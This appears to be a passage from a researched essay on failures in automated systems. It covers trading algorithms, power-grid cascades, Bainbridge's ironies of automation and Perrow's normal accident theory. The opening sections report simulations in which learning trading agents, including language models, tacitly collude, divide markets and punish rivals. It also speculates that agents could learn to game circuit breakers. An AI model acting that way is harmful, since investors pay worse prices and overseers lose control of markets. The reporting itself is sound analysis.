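Suppose large orders earn 10 on average and small ones earn 9. If a run of bad luck lowers the agent's score for large orders to 7, it switches to small ones. It then rarely tries a large order, so the score stays at 7. If good luck raises the score to 13 instead, the agent keeps placing large orders and the score drifts back to 10. Large orders are more exposed to random price movements, so the agent is more likely to abandon them wrongly. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity".

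The two kinds of restraint do not serve the designers' purpose equally well. An agent that punishes large orders is pursuing its reward effectively, while one that avoids large orders by mistake could earn more by trading more, since the other agent would not retaliate. The mistaken agent's learning procedure has still run exactly as coded, and both agents profit because they share the error.

The simulations also show who paid for the agents' profits (the units are arbitrary).

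| Contrarian investors | Random trading | Source of restraint | Average profit per agent | Average losses of others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many | Light | Punishment | 54 | Contrarian investors 108 |
| Many | Heavy | Learning bias | 54 | Contrarian investors 88, random traders 20 |
| Few | Moderate | Learning bias | 0.54 | Random traders 1.08 |

In the first of these markets, the agents earned about 10 per cent more than competing traders would have, which was roughly three-quarters of the extra profit a perfect cartel could have made. Weaker competition accounted for only about 5 of the 54 units of profit each agent made. The investors would have lost most of the money even if the agents had competed fully, because the agents knew the asset's value. The agents' restraint also made prices less accurate and the market less liquid.

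### How far the results apply to real markets

Real markets are much less favourable to this kind of learning. The simulated agents faced the same conditions for millions or billions of periods and always knew the asset's value. Most of the experiments had only two agents, and the extra profit shrank as the number of agents rose from four to nine. Hedge funds often train trading programs in simulated markets, which makes the long training less of an obstacle. But if a firm trains its program without its competitors' programs, the same mutual restraint may not develop.

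Other simulations suggest that the result does not depend on one algorithm or one kind of trader. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* reports that Frick (2026) found a more modern learning method could raise prices above competitive levels after much less training, though in a market for products instead of securities. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) reports that Cont and Xiong simulated market makers that learned to keep a wider gap between their buying and selling prices than competition would allow.

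Language models start with general knowledge about markets instead of an empty table of scores. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) cites work in which language models selling several goods in a simulated market divided the market among themselves. It also cites Henning and colleagues (2025), who had language models play a trading game in which human players often create price bubbles. The models mostly kept the price near the asset's known value.

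The best-known field evidence comes from outside finance. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used pricing patterns to infer when German petrol stations had adopted pricing software. Where two stations competed, their profit margins rose only if both had adopted it. The researchers could not inspect the software, so it is unclear whether the programs had learned to punish price cuts or raised prices for some other reason.

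Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling any of this collusion, because the word implies a secret agreement and Dou and colleagues say there was none. Their paper defines collusion by behaviour, as agents earning more than they would by competing, even though each could gain in the short term by abandoning its restraint. They also acknowledge that some researchers would not count restraint caused by a learning bias as collusion. Brown's point matters legally because competition law is generally concerned with communication or shared intent, but it matters less to the investors, who get a worse price either way.

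### The Bank of England's warnings

Jonathan Hall is an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system as a whole. In November 2026 he warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify market volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026).

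Hall had already raised two of these concerns in a May 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep?*. Global Trading's article of the same name reports that Hall warned of agents that might collude in ways that evade detection or worsen volatility. Financial Institutions News' *BoE looks at AI and financial stability* says the speech described two main risks: a brittle market in which agents behave too similarly, and agents whose incentives conflict with the public good. The clearest change in 2026 is that loss of liquidity appears as a separate concern. In October 2025, Hall had told members of Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that point, as Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

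The simulations by Dou and colleagues support Hall's concern about collusion better than Hall's other two concerns. Their simulated market maker always trades, so liquidity can shrink but never disappear. But the learning bias they found suggests how it could disappear. If market-making agents all suffered a large loss in the same crash, they could all learn to stay out of similar markets, and they would keep staying out because they would not be trading there to learn that conditions had improved. This is speculation, and no one has shown it happening in a real market.

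The Bank of England is using simulations to study herding, in which many agents buy or sell together. One project, Logos, puts AI agents in charge of investment portfolios in a simulated market. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank disputes the Treasury Committee's view that it has taken a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* reports that Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, has said that relying on a human to approve every action by an agent is "unlikely to be realistic".

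The Bank is also examining whether circuit breakers or emergency "kill switches" would help, according to Now Finance's *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤* (2026). If a breaker has a fixed threshold and selling just before a halt is profitable, an agent may learn to do so, which would produce the magnet effect without anyone planning it.

### Whether varied agents could steady a market

Learning agents could also make markets safer. The selling program in the Flash Crash followed a rule that did not include price. An agent rewarded for getting a good price could learn to slow its selling as buyers disappeared. Agents with better information about an asset's value could also buy when panic had made it cheap. Hall acknowledged such benefits in a 2024 speech and argued that regulators should reduce the risks while allowing the "positive possibilities", according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE speech monsters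 in the deep* (2024).

Much depends on whether the agents make different mistakes. Suppose 100 agents each estimate an asset's value with a typical error of $1. If their errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and the average estimate has a typical error of 10 cents. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average's typical error is about 71 cents, and adding more agents barely reduces it.

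*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that a market that copes well with many independent errors may not cope with errors shared by agents that train on similar data or run the same underlying model. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warns that common technologies and providers are tying financial firms more closely together. Variety between firms is therefore not enough to protect a market if their agents depend on the same model.

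### India's closing auction

In India, the head of an exchange blamed trading programs for real disruption in 2026, but there is little sign that learned strategies were involved. On 3 August the regulator, SEBI, introduced a closing auction for shares that have futures and options. Regular trading in these shares now stops at 3:15 p.m., and the auction sets the closing price, which was previously an average of trades over the last half hour.

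On the first day, the Nifty index of large companies jumped more than 200 points, or about 0.8 per cent, after regular trading ended. Futures and options continued trading until 3:40 p.m., and the gap between their prices and share prices temporarily widened, according to *Why Nifty Jumped 200 Points* (2026). The next day, the retailer Trent closed at 3,107.70 rupees on the National Stock Exchange (NSE) but at 3,070 on its rival, the BSE.

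In October Ashishkumar Chauhan, the NSE's chief executive, said traders should retrain their algorithms instead of asking SEBI to change the auction, as Lai reported in *NSE chief blames algos for India closing auction turmoil* (2026). This is plausible, because a program built to match the old closing price could spread its orders over the last half hour, which does not work when a single auction sets the price. Such a program would be operating as designed, but for the old way of setting the price.

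But Chauhan runs one of the exchanges that hold the auctions, and there are other explanations. Domestic institutions, brokers and the exchanges themselves had warned beforehand that India had too few buyers and sellers for a reliable auction, according to Prokerala's *NSE-BSE price gaps spark social media debate over new closing mechanism* (2026). Analysts also blamed the weekly expiry of derivatives and a new method for closing them, which forced some small investors out of their positions, according to *NSE-BSE Closing Price Gaps Ignite Market Debate* (2026).

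The auction later handled trades worth 39,718 crore rupees (about 397 billion) when index funds were adjusting their holdings. CINA Radio's *Rs 39,718 Crore Traded In 15 Minutes* (2026) notes that this does not prove the auction works well every day. Index funds place unusually large orders on such days, so the total is weak evidence that the auction attracts enough traders at other times. The price gaps were real, but the evidence does not establish how much unsuitable programs contributed to them. Chauhan's advice to "retrain" algorithms also does not show that they had learned their strategies, since firms may have needed only to rewrite fixed rules.

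### How much learning agents trade today

Some learning programs already operate in live markets. Dou and colleagues note that the SEC has approved a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning, that large digital platforms have deployed trading bots also trained with it, and that leading hedge funds are adopting AI for trading. They do not estimate what share of trading these programs do.

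The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed financial firms about AI agents in 2026. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), 46 per cent of respondents had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22 per cent had agents with conditional autonomy and 2 per cent had agents with broad autonomy. These figures cover all financial uses, so the share of firms that let agents trade freely could be smaller. The Financial Policy Committee considers that firms make limited use of such agents in the most important financial functions.

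This limited use may help explain why evidence of harm from learning traders still comes from simulations. Sudden selling and the disappearance of buyers have happened in real markets, but the well-documented cases involved fixed-rule programs and human decisions. No public evidence yet links a market crash, or collusion between securities traders, to strategies that programs learned themselves.

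## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares eight cases in which automated systems followed fixed rules. The times run from the first harmful automatic action to the main damage, but those for the two aircraft start at take-off and the one for China starts at the market's opening.

| Case | Rule | Information missing | Feedback | Time to harm | Similar devices | Component failure | Could the harm be undone? |
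|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash, 2010 | Sell 9% of the last minute's volume | How much volume was resale of the same contracts | Positive | 13 minutes | One selling program, many trading programs with tight limits | None established | Partly: exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Send orders until told to stop | That the orders were already full | None | Immediate, growing for 45 minutes | One server, later eight | Yes: old order code | No |
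| US fund halts, 2015 | Halt at a price limit, reopen near the last trade | What the fund was worth | Positive: one halt led to another | Minutes | One rule for all funds; 327 products halted | None found | Prices recovered, but many sellers had already lost money |
| China, 2016 | Halt at 5%, close at 7% | That traders might sell early to avoid a halt | Probably positive | Under 30 minutes on 7 January | One breaker for the whole market | None found | The regulator suspended the rule, but prices kept falling |
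| North American blackout, 2003 | Trip a line if voltage divided by current is too low | Whether there was a fault or only a heavy load | Positive | 7 minutes after the Sammis–Star trip | 14 line relays, then hundreds of generators | Yes: alarms and a breaker | Power returned within about four days |
| Iberian blackout, 2025 | Keep reactive power in proportion to output; trip at high voltage | Whether the voltage was already too high | Positive | Under 90 seconds | Many wind and solar plants | Some plants tripped too early | Power returned within 16 hours |
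| Virginia data centres, 2024 | Switch to backup after three dips in a minute | The utility's reconnection sequence | None (positive in 2026) | 16 seconds | Thousands of power supplies | Yes: a lightning arrester | Yes, within hours |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19 | Trim the nose down while the angle reads high | Whether the sensor was right | A false reading disabled a self-correcting loop | 13 and 6 minutes | One program on each aircraft | Yes: the sensor | No: 346 people died |

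A component broke or missed its specification in five of the eight cases, and the three with no known component failure all come from stock markets. The broken part was sometimes minor, like the lightning arrester in Virginia. These are well-known accidents rather than a random sample, so they can't show how often components fail in accidents generally.

### How protecting one part burdens the rest

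In most of these cases, a rule protected one part of a system by moving a burden to another. A relay that trips an overloaded line protects that line but shifts its power to neighbouring lines. A trading firm that stops buying in a crash limits its own losses, and sellers have to find another buyer. A data centre that switches to batteries keeps its computers running but leaves the grid with surplus power.

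When one part of a system passes its burden to the others, it does little harm as long as they have room to spare. It becomes dangerous when the others follow the same rule, because they all try to pass on the burden at about the same time. In the blackouts, this also happened faster than operators could respond. Spanish operators still had shunt reactors they could have used to lower the voltage, but no time to connect them.

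Knight Capital fits this pattern poorly, since its router was not a protective system and there was no feedback loop. The fund halts of August 2015 did involve a loop, but speed wasn't the main problem. Each halt lasted at least five minutes, so buyers had time to offer a fair price, but the reopening rule did not let them trade at it.

The 737 MAX is the clearest exception because there was no cascade across many devices. The two aircraft shared a design that allowed the same accident to happen twice, but the first crash did not cause the second, which happened more than four months later. MCAS also left the pilots time to act. It waited five seconds after each correction, and the Lion Air crew countered it more than 20 times, but they had too little information to understand what they were working against. The case does fit one part of the pattern, since Boeing's design left the pilots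 to deal with a bad sensor reading.

### The arithmetic of a cascade

Researchers often describe a cascade as a branching process, a mathematical model that also describes family trees and epidemics. Suppose each trip causes r further trips on average. The first trip causes r more, those cause r × r more, and so on. As long as r is below 1, the expected total, including the first trip, is:

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

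The same increase in r adds much more to the expected total when r is already high. Raising r from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the total from 2 trips to 2.5, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 increases the total from 5 to 10. At r = 1 the expected total has no limit.

Cascade sizes vary widely around the average. Suppose the number of further trips each trip causes follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of independent chance events. At r = 0.9, about 41 per cent of cascades end with the first trip, and fewer than one in fifty exceed a hundred trips. Those few long cascades account for much of the average. Even at r = 1.1, about 82 per cent of cascades stop by themselves. The rest keep growing until there are no devices left to trip.

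The same formula gave the trading volume in the Flash Crash example, where r was 0.72, and it can also describe disconnected megawatts. In Virginia in July 2026, the second wave of disconnections was 37 per cent as large as the first. If later waves had continued at that ratio, the total would have reached about 4,700 MW instead of 4,069 MW.

### Why shared settings and heavy load raise r

A simple way to estimate r is to multiply the number of devices that a trip could affect by the chance that each of them trips. If a trip affects five devices with a sensitive setting, and each has a 10 per cent chance of tripping, r is 0.5. If the owners of four more nearby devices copy the setting, r rises to 0.9 and the expected total rises from 2 trips to 10. Heavy load can also raise r to 0.9 without any new devices, if it leaves the original five so close to their limits that each has an 18 per cent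 chance of tripping.

Devices with identical settings and similar readings also tend to trip together, which this average does not show. A small disturbance may therefore trip none of them, and a slightly larger one may trip them all.

In *Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events in electric power*, Dobson and Carreras (2010) measured r from a North American utility's records of 8,864 line outages over ten years. They started a new cascade whenever more than an hour passed between outages, and a new stage within a cascade whenever more than a minute passed. The 6,254 outages in the first stage led to 1,143 in the second, or 0.18 each. The ratio then rose to 0.38, 0.52 and 0.68 before levelling off at roughly 0.75.

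The overall average of r was only 0.29, which implies a total of about 1.4 outages for each initial one. At 0.75 the expected total is 4, so the average greatly understates the danger once a cascade is under way. One likely reason for the rise is that each lost line reduces the grid's spare capacity. Another is that long cascades are more likely to start when the grid is already in trouble, in which case r may have been high from the beginning.

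Outage records provide some direct evidence that stress matters. Dobson (2018), in *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric in utility line outage*, fitted a curve to 14 years of outages and estimated that 0.5 per cent of cascades reach ten or more stages, compared with 1.0 per cent during the busiest hours of the day and 3.7 per cent during storms. The storm figure probably overstates how much outages cause one another, because a storm can knock down several lines independently within an hour, and the method would count them as one cascade.

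*Large Blackouts in North America* (Hines, Apt and Talukdar, 2009) reports that blackouts were 3.9 times as frequent between 3 and 7 p.m. as between 11 p.m. and 2 a.m. Storms are also more common in the afternoon, so heavy load can't explain the whole difference. Researchers can separate the two in computer models by changing the load and leaving out the weather. *Examining Criticality of Blackouts in Power System Models with Cascading Events* (Dobson, Chen and colleagues, 2002) uses three models to study a critical load at which the average blackout suddenly becomes much larger.

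### What the branching model leaves out

The branching model predicts how many lines will trip, but not which ones. It also ignores the physics of power flow, which can make one trip overload a line far away. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) points out that earlier versions followed only one type of outage, but line trips, load shedding and isolated substations can all occur in the same blackout. The basic model also leaves out operators who intervene and trips that help by separating a failing region from a healthy one, as some did in 2003.

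Even so, when Dobson and Carreras let r change from stage to stage, the model closely matched the number of outages in real cascades. They had estimated r from the same records, so the match shows that the model can describe the data but doesn't test its forecasts. They also calculated that reducing r early does more to prevent long cascades than reducing it by the same amount later. This fits the 2003 investigators' conclusion that cutting power to some customers in Ohio early enough could have prevented the blackout.

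### How often very large blackouts happen

On a bell curve, most values lie close to the average and extreme ones are vanishingly rare. Blackout sizes do not follow this pattern. Carreras, Newman and colleagues (2004), in *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series of Electric Power System*, examined 427 North American blackouts from 1984 to 1998 and found that their sizes roughly followed a power law, in which the share of blackouts larger than x is proportional to:

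x^(−α)

Blackouts ten times as large are one-tenth as common if α is 1, and about one-sixteenth as common if α is 1.2. Half of the blackouts were related to weather, but leaving those out barely changed the shape of the curve.

A later analysis shows how badly a bell curve fits blackout sizes. Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2016), in *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk*, studied 22 years of records. For the 111 blackouts of at least 100 MW on the western grid, they estimated an average of about 1,500 MW and a standard deviation of about 4,500 MW. The largest cut off 30,390 MW. Under a bell curve with that average and standard deviation, the chance of any given blackout being that large would be less than one in ten billion.

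Because very large blackouts are rare, averages are unreliable. In simulations, the average for a single year fell within 500 MW of the true average only 15 per cent of the time. A grid can therefore look for years much safer than it is, because no very large blackout has happened.

Carreras, Newman and Dobson also found that blackouts above 1,000 MW have a higher total expected cost than blackouts between 100 and 1,000 MW, even though they are rarer. The total is roughly 12 times as high if larger blackouts also last longer, as they assumed, but less than 3 times as high if cost rises only in proportion to the power lost. The lower figure is safer because Hines and colleagues found no significant link between a blackout's size and its duration, although the records of duration were poor.

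### The dispute over the curve

Researchers agree that large blackouts are surprisingly common, but disagree about whether a power law describes their sizes. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman warned in *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007) that many different distributions look like a straight line on the graphs used to identify power laws. For blackouts, they found that a power law fitted better than an exponential distribution, in which frequency falls much faster as size increases, but the difference was too uncertain to trust. They also could not rule out a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the sizes follow a bell curve.

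Hines and colleagues found stronger support for a power law after removing small blackouts, which utilities reported unevenly, and adjusting for growth in demand. The power law fitted far better than a Weibull distribution, which includes the exponential as a special case. This is good evidence against a distribution that drops off quickly, but it does not rule out a log-normal one.

The choice matters most for blackouts larger than any on record. Hines and colleagues extended their power law and calculated that a once-in-a-century North American blackout would cut off 186,000 MW. That is more than the roughly 150,000 MW that Carreras, Newman and Dobson give as the largest possible blackout on the whole western grid. Estimates like this need caution because a power law does not include the limit on how much power a grid can lose.

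The cause of the pattern is also in dispute. Carreras and colleagues suggested in 2004 that grids stay close to the point where large cascades become likely. Growing demand uses up spare capacity, a blackout prompts engineers to strengthen the parts involved, and demand then grows again. They compared this to steadily adding grains to a sandpile, which sets off avalanches of every size. The blackout records closely resembled those of a simulated sandpile, but similar statistics can have different causes.

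*Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart, 2020) proposes that blackout sizes follow a power law because city sizes do. When line failures split a grid into islands, the size of the shortage depends mainly on the largest city in an island without enough power. The paper reports similar values of the power-law exponent α for American cities and American blackouts. In its simulations of the German grid, at least 90 per cent of blackouts involved only one such split. The simulated grid was too small to produce a power law, so these results do not confirm the proposed explanation.

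If they are right, a power law in blackout sizes is not evidence that r is close to 1. A branching process with r fixed at 1 would give an α of 0.5, but estimates from North American blackouts range from about 0.8 to 1.3. *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (Hartmann, Deng and colleagues, 2023) concludes that nobody has yet fully explained the pattern.

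Recent work has found the same pattern in local networks. In *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system with the number of outages*, Ahmad and Dobson (2026) examined six years of records from a utility in the north-eastern United States. They identified 558 events with at least ten outages each, the largest with 1,540, and estimated α at 1.3. Bad weather can break many local lines separately, so a very large event need not be a cascade and is, by itself, weak evidence that automatic devices set one another off. The largest possible blackout has probably not happened yet, according to *Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI* (2026).

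### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Rare events are also hard for operators to handle. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can make an operator's job harder by taking away the easy parts. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to people. Operators then spend most of their time watching a machine that works, and have to take over when something unusual goes wrong.

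Operators who monitor an automated system get little chance to practise controlling it themselves. Manual skills fade without use, and people find it harder to recall knowledge they seldom need. Operators also lack an up-to-date picture of what the system is doing. Bainbridge noted that those who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who has to take over suddenly from a machine doesn't have that time.

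Watching the machine is difficult in itself. Bainbridge cited experiments from 1950 showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An automatic alarm can monitor the machine instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. That problem arose in FirstEnergy's control room in Ohio 20 years after Bainbridge's paper.

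The evidence for lost skills is less direct. Bainbridge cited studies in which experienced operators adjusted a process smoothly while beginners overshot the target. These studies show that experience helps, but they did not follow experienced operators who had stopped practising. The 737 MAX crashes don't clearly show lost skills either, because skilled pilots in regular practice might also have struggled. Indonesian investigators criticised the Lion Air crew's manual flying, but both crews faced confusing warnings, and Boeing had not told the Lion Air pilots about MCAS.

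Other cases show that people can manage automatic systems well. After the data centres disconnected in July 2026, PJM's operators brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes. This is consistent with Bainbridge, because balancing supply and demand is their everyday work. Bainbridge expected operators who often step in to keep their skills, and thought the most reliable systems might need the most operator training because their operators rarely step in.

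Bainbridge recommended regular periods of manual control, or practice on simulators where that is impractical. Since nobody can rehearse a fault they haven't foreseen, training for extreme situations should teach general strategies instead of specific responses. Such training would have helped little in the last 90 seconds before the Iberian blackout. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge thought only a reliable automatic response would do. In Bainbridge's view, if engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they should not build the system.

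## Normal accident theory and its critics

The sociologist Charles Perrow, like Bainbridge, thought that people should do without some systems. In his book *Normal Accidents*, published in 1984, a year after Bainbridge's paper, he argued that in certain systems small failures will eventually combine into a large accident, however carefully people design and run those systems. Perrow called such accidents normal because they are inevitable, though he accepted that they may be very rare. He compared them to death: "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once" (quoted in *Normal Accidents*, Ohio University's summary of the book).

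### The accident at Three Mile Island

Perrow's main example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. It began when two pumps in the cooling system stopped, probably because about a cup of leaked water had caused a false control signal. Emergency pumps started, but the valves on their pipes were still closed because workers had not reopened them after maintenance two days earlier. A repair tag hid one of the two warning lights.

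The reactor shut down automatically, but nuclear fuel keeps producing heat for days after a shutdown. The pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to reduce it but then stuck open. Cooling water escaped through the valve for 140 minutes. A control room light indicated that the valve was closed, but the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. All four failures (the pumps, the closed valves, the stuck valve and the misleading light) occurred within 13 seconds.

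The operators then made matters worse by following their training. Emergency pumps were forcing water into the reactor, and a gauge showed that a connected tank was filling up. The operators had been taught never to let this tank fill completely, because without its cushion of steam a pressure shock could break the pipes. No instrument measured the water level in the reactor, and the other readings suggested that the reactor had enough water, so they reduced the flow. More than half of the core melted. In *Accidents, Normal* (2001), Perrow credits the insight that saved the rest of the core to someone who arrived about two hours into the accident. Perrow thought the operators could easily have handled any one of the four failures by itself.

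### Complexity and coupling

According to Perrow, two properties make a system prone to normal accidents. The first is interactive complexity, which means that parts of the system can interact in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't see or quickly understand. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one process to warm another has this property, because trouble in either process can show up in both. Perrow calls an assembly line linear because, if one station breaks down, the effect on the next is obvious.

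The second property is tight coupling. A tightly coupled system has little slack between its parts, a fixed order of steps, only one way to reach its goal, and few spare materials or people. Perrow arranged whole industries on a chart by these two properties.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams | Nuclear plants, aircraft |
| Loose coupling | Post offices, most manufacturing | Universities, research firms |

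When a dam breaks, nobody can stop the flood, but the cause is usually easy to understand. A university has many unexpected interactions, but its staff have time to replace an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. Normal accidents belong in the top right of the chart, where problems interact in unexpected ways and spread before anyone understands them.

A system can be vulnerable to normal accidents even if most of its interactions are linear. Perrow suggested that about 90 per cent of the interactions in a vulnerable system might be linear, compared with 99 per cent in a safer one. If each system has 1,000 interactions, 100 could surprise the operators of the vulnerable system, compared with 10 in the safer one.

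### Why safeguards can add danger

Engineers often respond to an accident by adding alarms and backups. Perrow argued that these additions also give parts new ways to affect one another. Ten parts can form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. Adding an eleventh, such as a backup pump, raises those numbers to 55 and 165. Most of the new combinations are harmless, but no one can test them all.

A safety committee insisted on adding a piece of zirconium sheet metal to the Fermi reactor near Detroit, solely as a protective device. The coolant tore the metal loose, and it blocked the flow to part of the core, where some of the fuel melted. The piece did not appear on the blueprints. Perrow classed the accident as a component failure instead of a normal accident.

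Backups also help less when a single cause can disable all of them. If a valve fails to close once in every 100 attempts, two valves that fail independently would both fail once in 10,000. But if dirt in the pipe also jams all the valves at once in one of every 500 attempts, the pair fails about 21 times in 10,000. Adding a third identical valve would reduce that only to about 20.

A backup can even encourage people to take risks. In 1986 NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in cold weather, partly because its managers trusted a second rubber seal to hold if the first one failed. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues note in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009) that the first seal's failure led to the second's. They agree with Perrow that backups have limits, but argue that engineers have other ways to make a system safer. Replacing a hazardous material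 or separating two processes can both remove a danger and simplify the system.

### The organisational dilemma and Perrow's conclusion

Perrow also thought that complexity and tight coupling require opposite kinds of management. Tight coupling leaves no time for discussion, so operators should follow instructions from people who have a view of the whole system. But complexity produces unexpected interactions that first appear at a particular pump or screen, and the operators there need freedom to depart from instructions that don't fit the situation. Perrow saw no clear way to do both without a costly redesign.

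Automatic devices do not resolve this dilemma. Perrow wanted to give local operators more freedom because they might understand an unexpected event. A relay also acts locally, and much faster, but it follows a rule that someone chose in advance, so it lacks the judgement that made local control attractive.

Perrow sorted technologies by how much harm an accident could do and how much the alternatives would cost. He wanted to abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons, restrict some shipping and DNA research, and tolerate but improve chemical plants, mining and air traffic control.

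This conclusion depends on how one counts harm. A 1985 review of *Normal Accidents* in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law* criticises Perrow for largely ignoring ordinary pollution, which harms people without any accident. The omission favours coal, one of the alternatives he suggested to nuclear power.

### The research on high-reliability organisations

Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues took a more hopeful view. They studied organisations that ran dangerous technology with very few accidents, including American aircraft carriers, air traffic control and power companies. Later researchers summarised the habits these organisations shared. Staff look for small errors, question simple explanations, watch operations closely and practise dealing with surprises. In an emergency, decisions pass to whoever knows most about the problem, regardless of rank.

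The last habit seems to answer Perrow's dilemma. A navy has a strict chain of command, but even the lowest-ranking sailor on an aircraft carrier can abort a landing. Leveson and her co-authors reply that this is an unusually easy decision to delegate, because aborting is almost always safe when there is little other traffic. At a busy airport, a pilot who aborts a landing may fly too close to an aircraft taking off from a crossing runway, and the pilot lacks the information to rule that out.

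The researchers' choice of cases also weakens their argument. They picked organisations with good records and looked for shared habits, so they could not tell whether organisations with poor records shared them too. The carriers were operating in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flights in bad weather, and their technology had changed slowly. Leveson and colleagues add that air traffic control is safe largely because its designers made it loosely coupled, with wide gaps between aircraft and limited contact between sectors. The studies are evidence that good organisations can run some hazardous systems safely, but not that anyone can do so when the system is both complex and tightly coupled.

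Min and Borch (2022), in *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*, interviewed people at 141 institutions and spent time at a London trading firm that had adopted high-reliability practices. They recommend these practices to other firms, partly to prevent failures like Knight Capital's. But they also argue that such practices can make a market less stable, as when many firms paused trading at the same time in the Flash Crash. The high-reliability studies mostly treated each organisation separately, so they largely did not address this problem.

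### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in a 1993 book on accidents and near misses in the American nuclear weapons system. According to Perrow, Sagan found that high-reliability theory explained these events less well than normal accident theory did. Sagan added two reasons to expect accidents: people can deal with only limited information, and groups within an organisation protect their own interests, so training suffers and lessons go unlearned.

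Perrow had an obvious interest in this result, and the same history can support the other side. Leveson and her co-authors point out that no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than 60 years. The near misses might show that people were lucky or that the safeguards worked. Deciding between these explanations would require estimating how close each incident came to disaster, which a list of incidents is not enough to do.

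### Vague terms and the meaning of "inevitable"

The sociologist Andrew Hopkins, one of the theory's most persistent critics, argues in *The limits of normal accident theory* that it covers very few accidents, defines its concepts poorly, is wrong in some crucial respects and has little relevance to policy.

Perrow partly conceded the point about definitions. In a footnote that Leveson and her co-authors quote, he admitted that he might have inferred an industry's place on the chart from a rough idea of how often it had normal accidents. If so, the chart can't also explain those accidents. The chart also treats each industry as uniform, although one reactor design may be much more tightly coupled than another.

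The remedy is to measure complexity and coupling before counting accidents. Perrow cites work in which Frederick Wolf and Eli Berniker did this for petrochemical plants and found support for the theory. This is the right kind of test, but a single industry is a narrow basis for a general theory.

The claim that accidents are inevitable is harder to test. If a plant has a probability p of a major accident each year, the chance of at least one accident in n plant-years is:

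1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a hundred plants run for 30 years. If each plant has a one in 1,000 chance of an accident each year, the chance of at least one accident is 95 per cent. If the annual chance is one in 100,000, it is about 3 per cent. Given enough time, an accident becomes almost certain in both cases, but only the first is a strong reason to close the plants. Perrow's theory does not give the annual chance of an accident, so calling an accident inevitable does not settle whether to abandon the technology.

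Low accident rates don't refute normal accident theory, because Perrow said that normal accidents could be rare and that ordinary component failures were far more common. This weakens an objection from Leveson and her co-authors, who argue that aircraft and nuclear weapons should have high accident rates if the theory is right, yet mining, which Perrow rated as less vulnerable, has been much more dangerous. However, a theory compatible with almost any accident rate is not much use for prediction.

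### Whether Three Mile Island was a normal accident

In *Was Three Mile Island a ‘Normal Accident’?* (2001), Hopkins argues that even Perrow's main example does not fit the theory, because management failures readily explain it. Some of the best evidence for this comes from Perrow's own *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981). It describes a September 1977 accident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had the same kind of relief valve. As at Three Mile Island, the valve stuck open and the operators reduced the emergency water. The reactor was running at only 9 per cent of its capacity, which helped them find the cause before any damage occurred.

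An engineer from the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, investigated and recommended warning every plant with similar equipment. His memo circulated within the company for months, but the company did not send the warning until after the accident at Three Mile Island.

Perrow answered that warnings stand out only after an accident. American nuclear plants were sending their regulator about 2,000 event reports a year. Some of Babcock & Wilcox's own experts feared that the memo's advice would lead operators to overfill the tank. They had some reason to, because the new instructions proved dangerous at another plant a few months later and had to be changed again.

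Hopkins has the stronger argument. The memo described the operators' mistake and followed a nearly identical accident, so it was more than one of thousands of vague warnings. But "management failure" is also a loose category. After almost any accident, investigators can find a manager who might have acted differently, so they should use the label only when there is evidence that the manager had good reason to act at the time.

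Perrow applied his theory more narrowly than many of his readers did. MIT Technology Review's *Normal Accidents* (2000) describes the disasters at Bhopal and Chernobyl, the loss of Challenger and the Exxon Valdez oil spill as perfect confirmation of his warnings. Perrow wrote that none of the four was truly a normal accident, because designers, managers and workers had made large, avoidable mistakes. According to Min and Borch, he also denied that the 2008 financial crisis was a normal accident and blamed it on wrongdoing by financiers.

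Perrow thought normal accidents were a small minority even in nuclear power. American plants reported roughly 3,000 events each year. He estimated that 10 per cent of these were accidents as he defined them, and that 5 to 10 per cent of those accidents were normal accidents. That is 15 to 30 a year, most of them minor.

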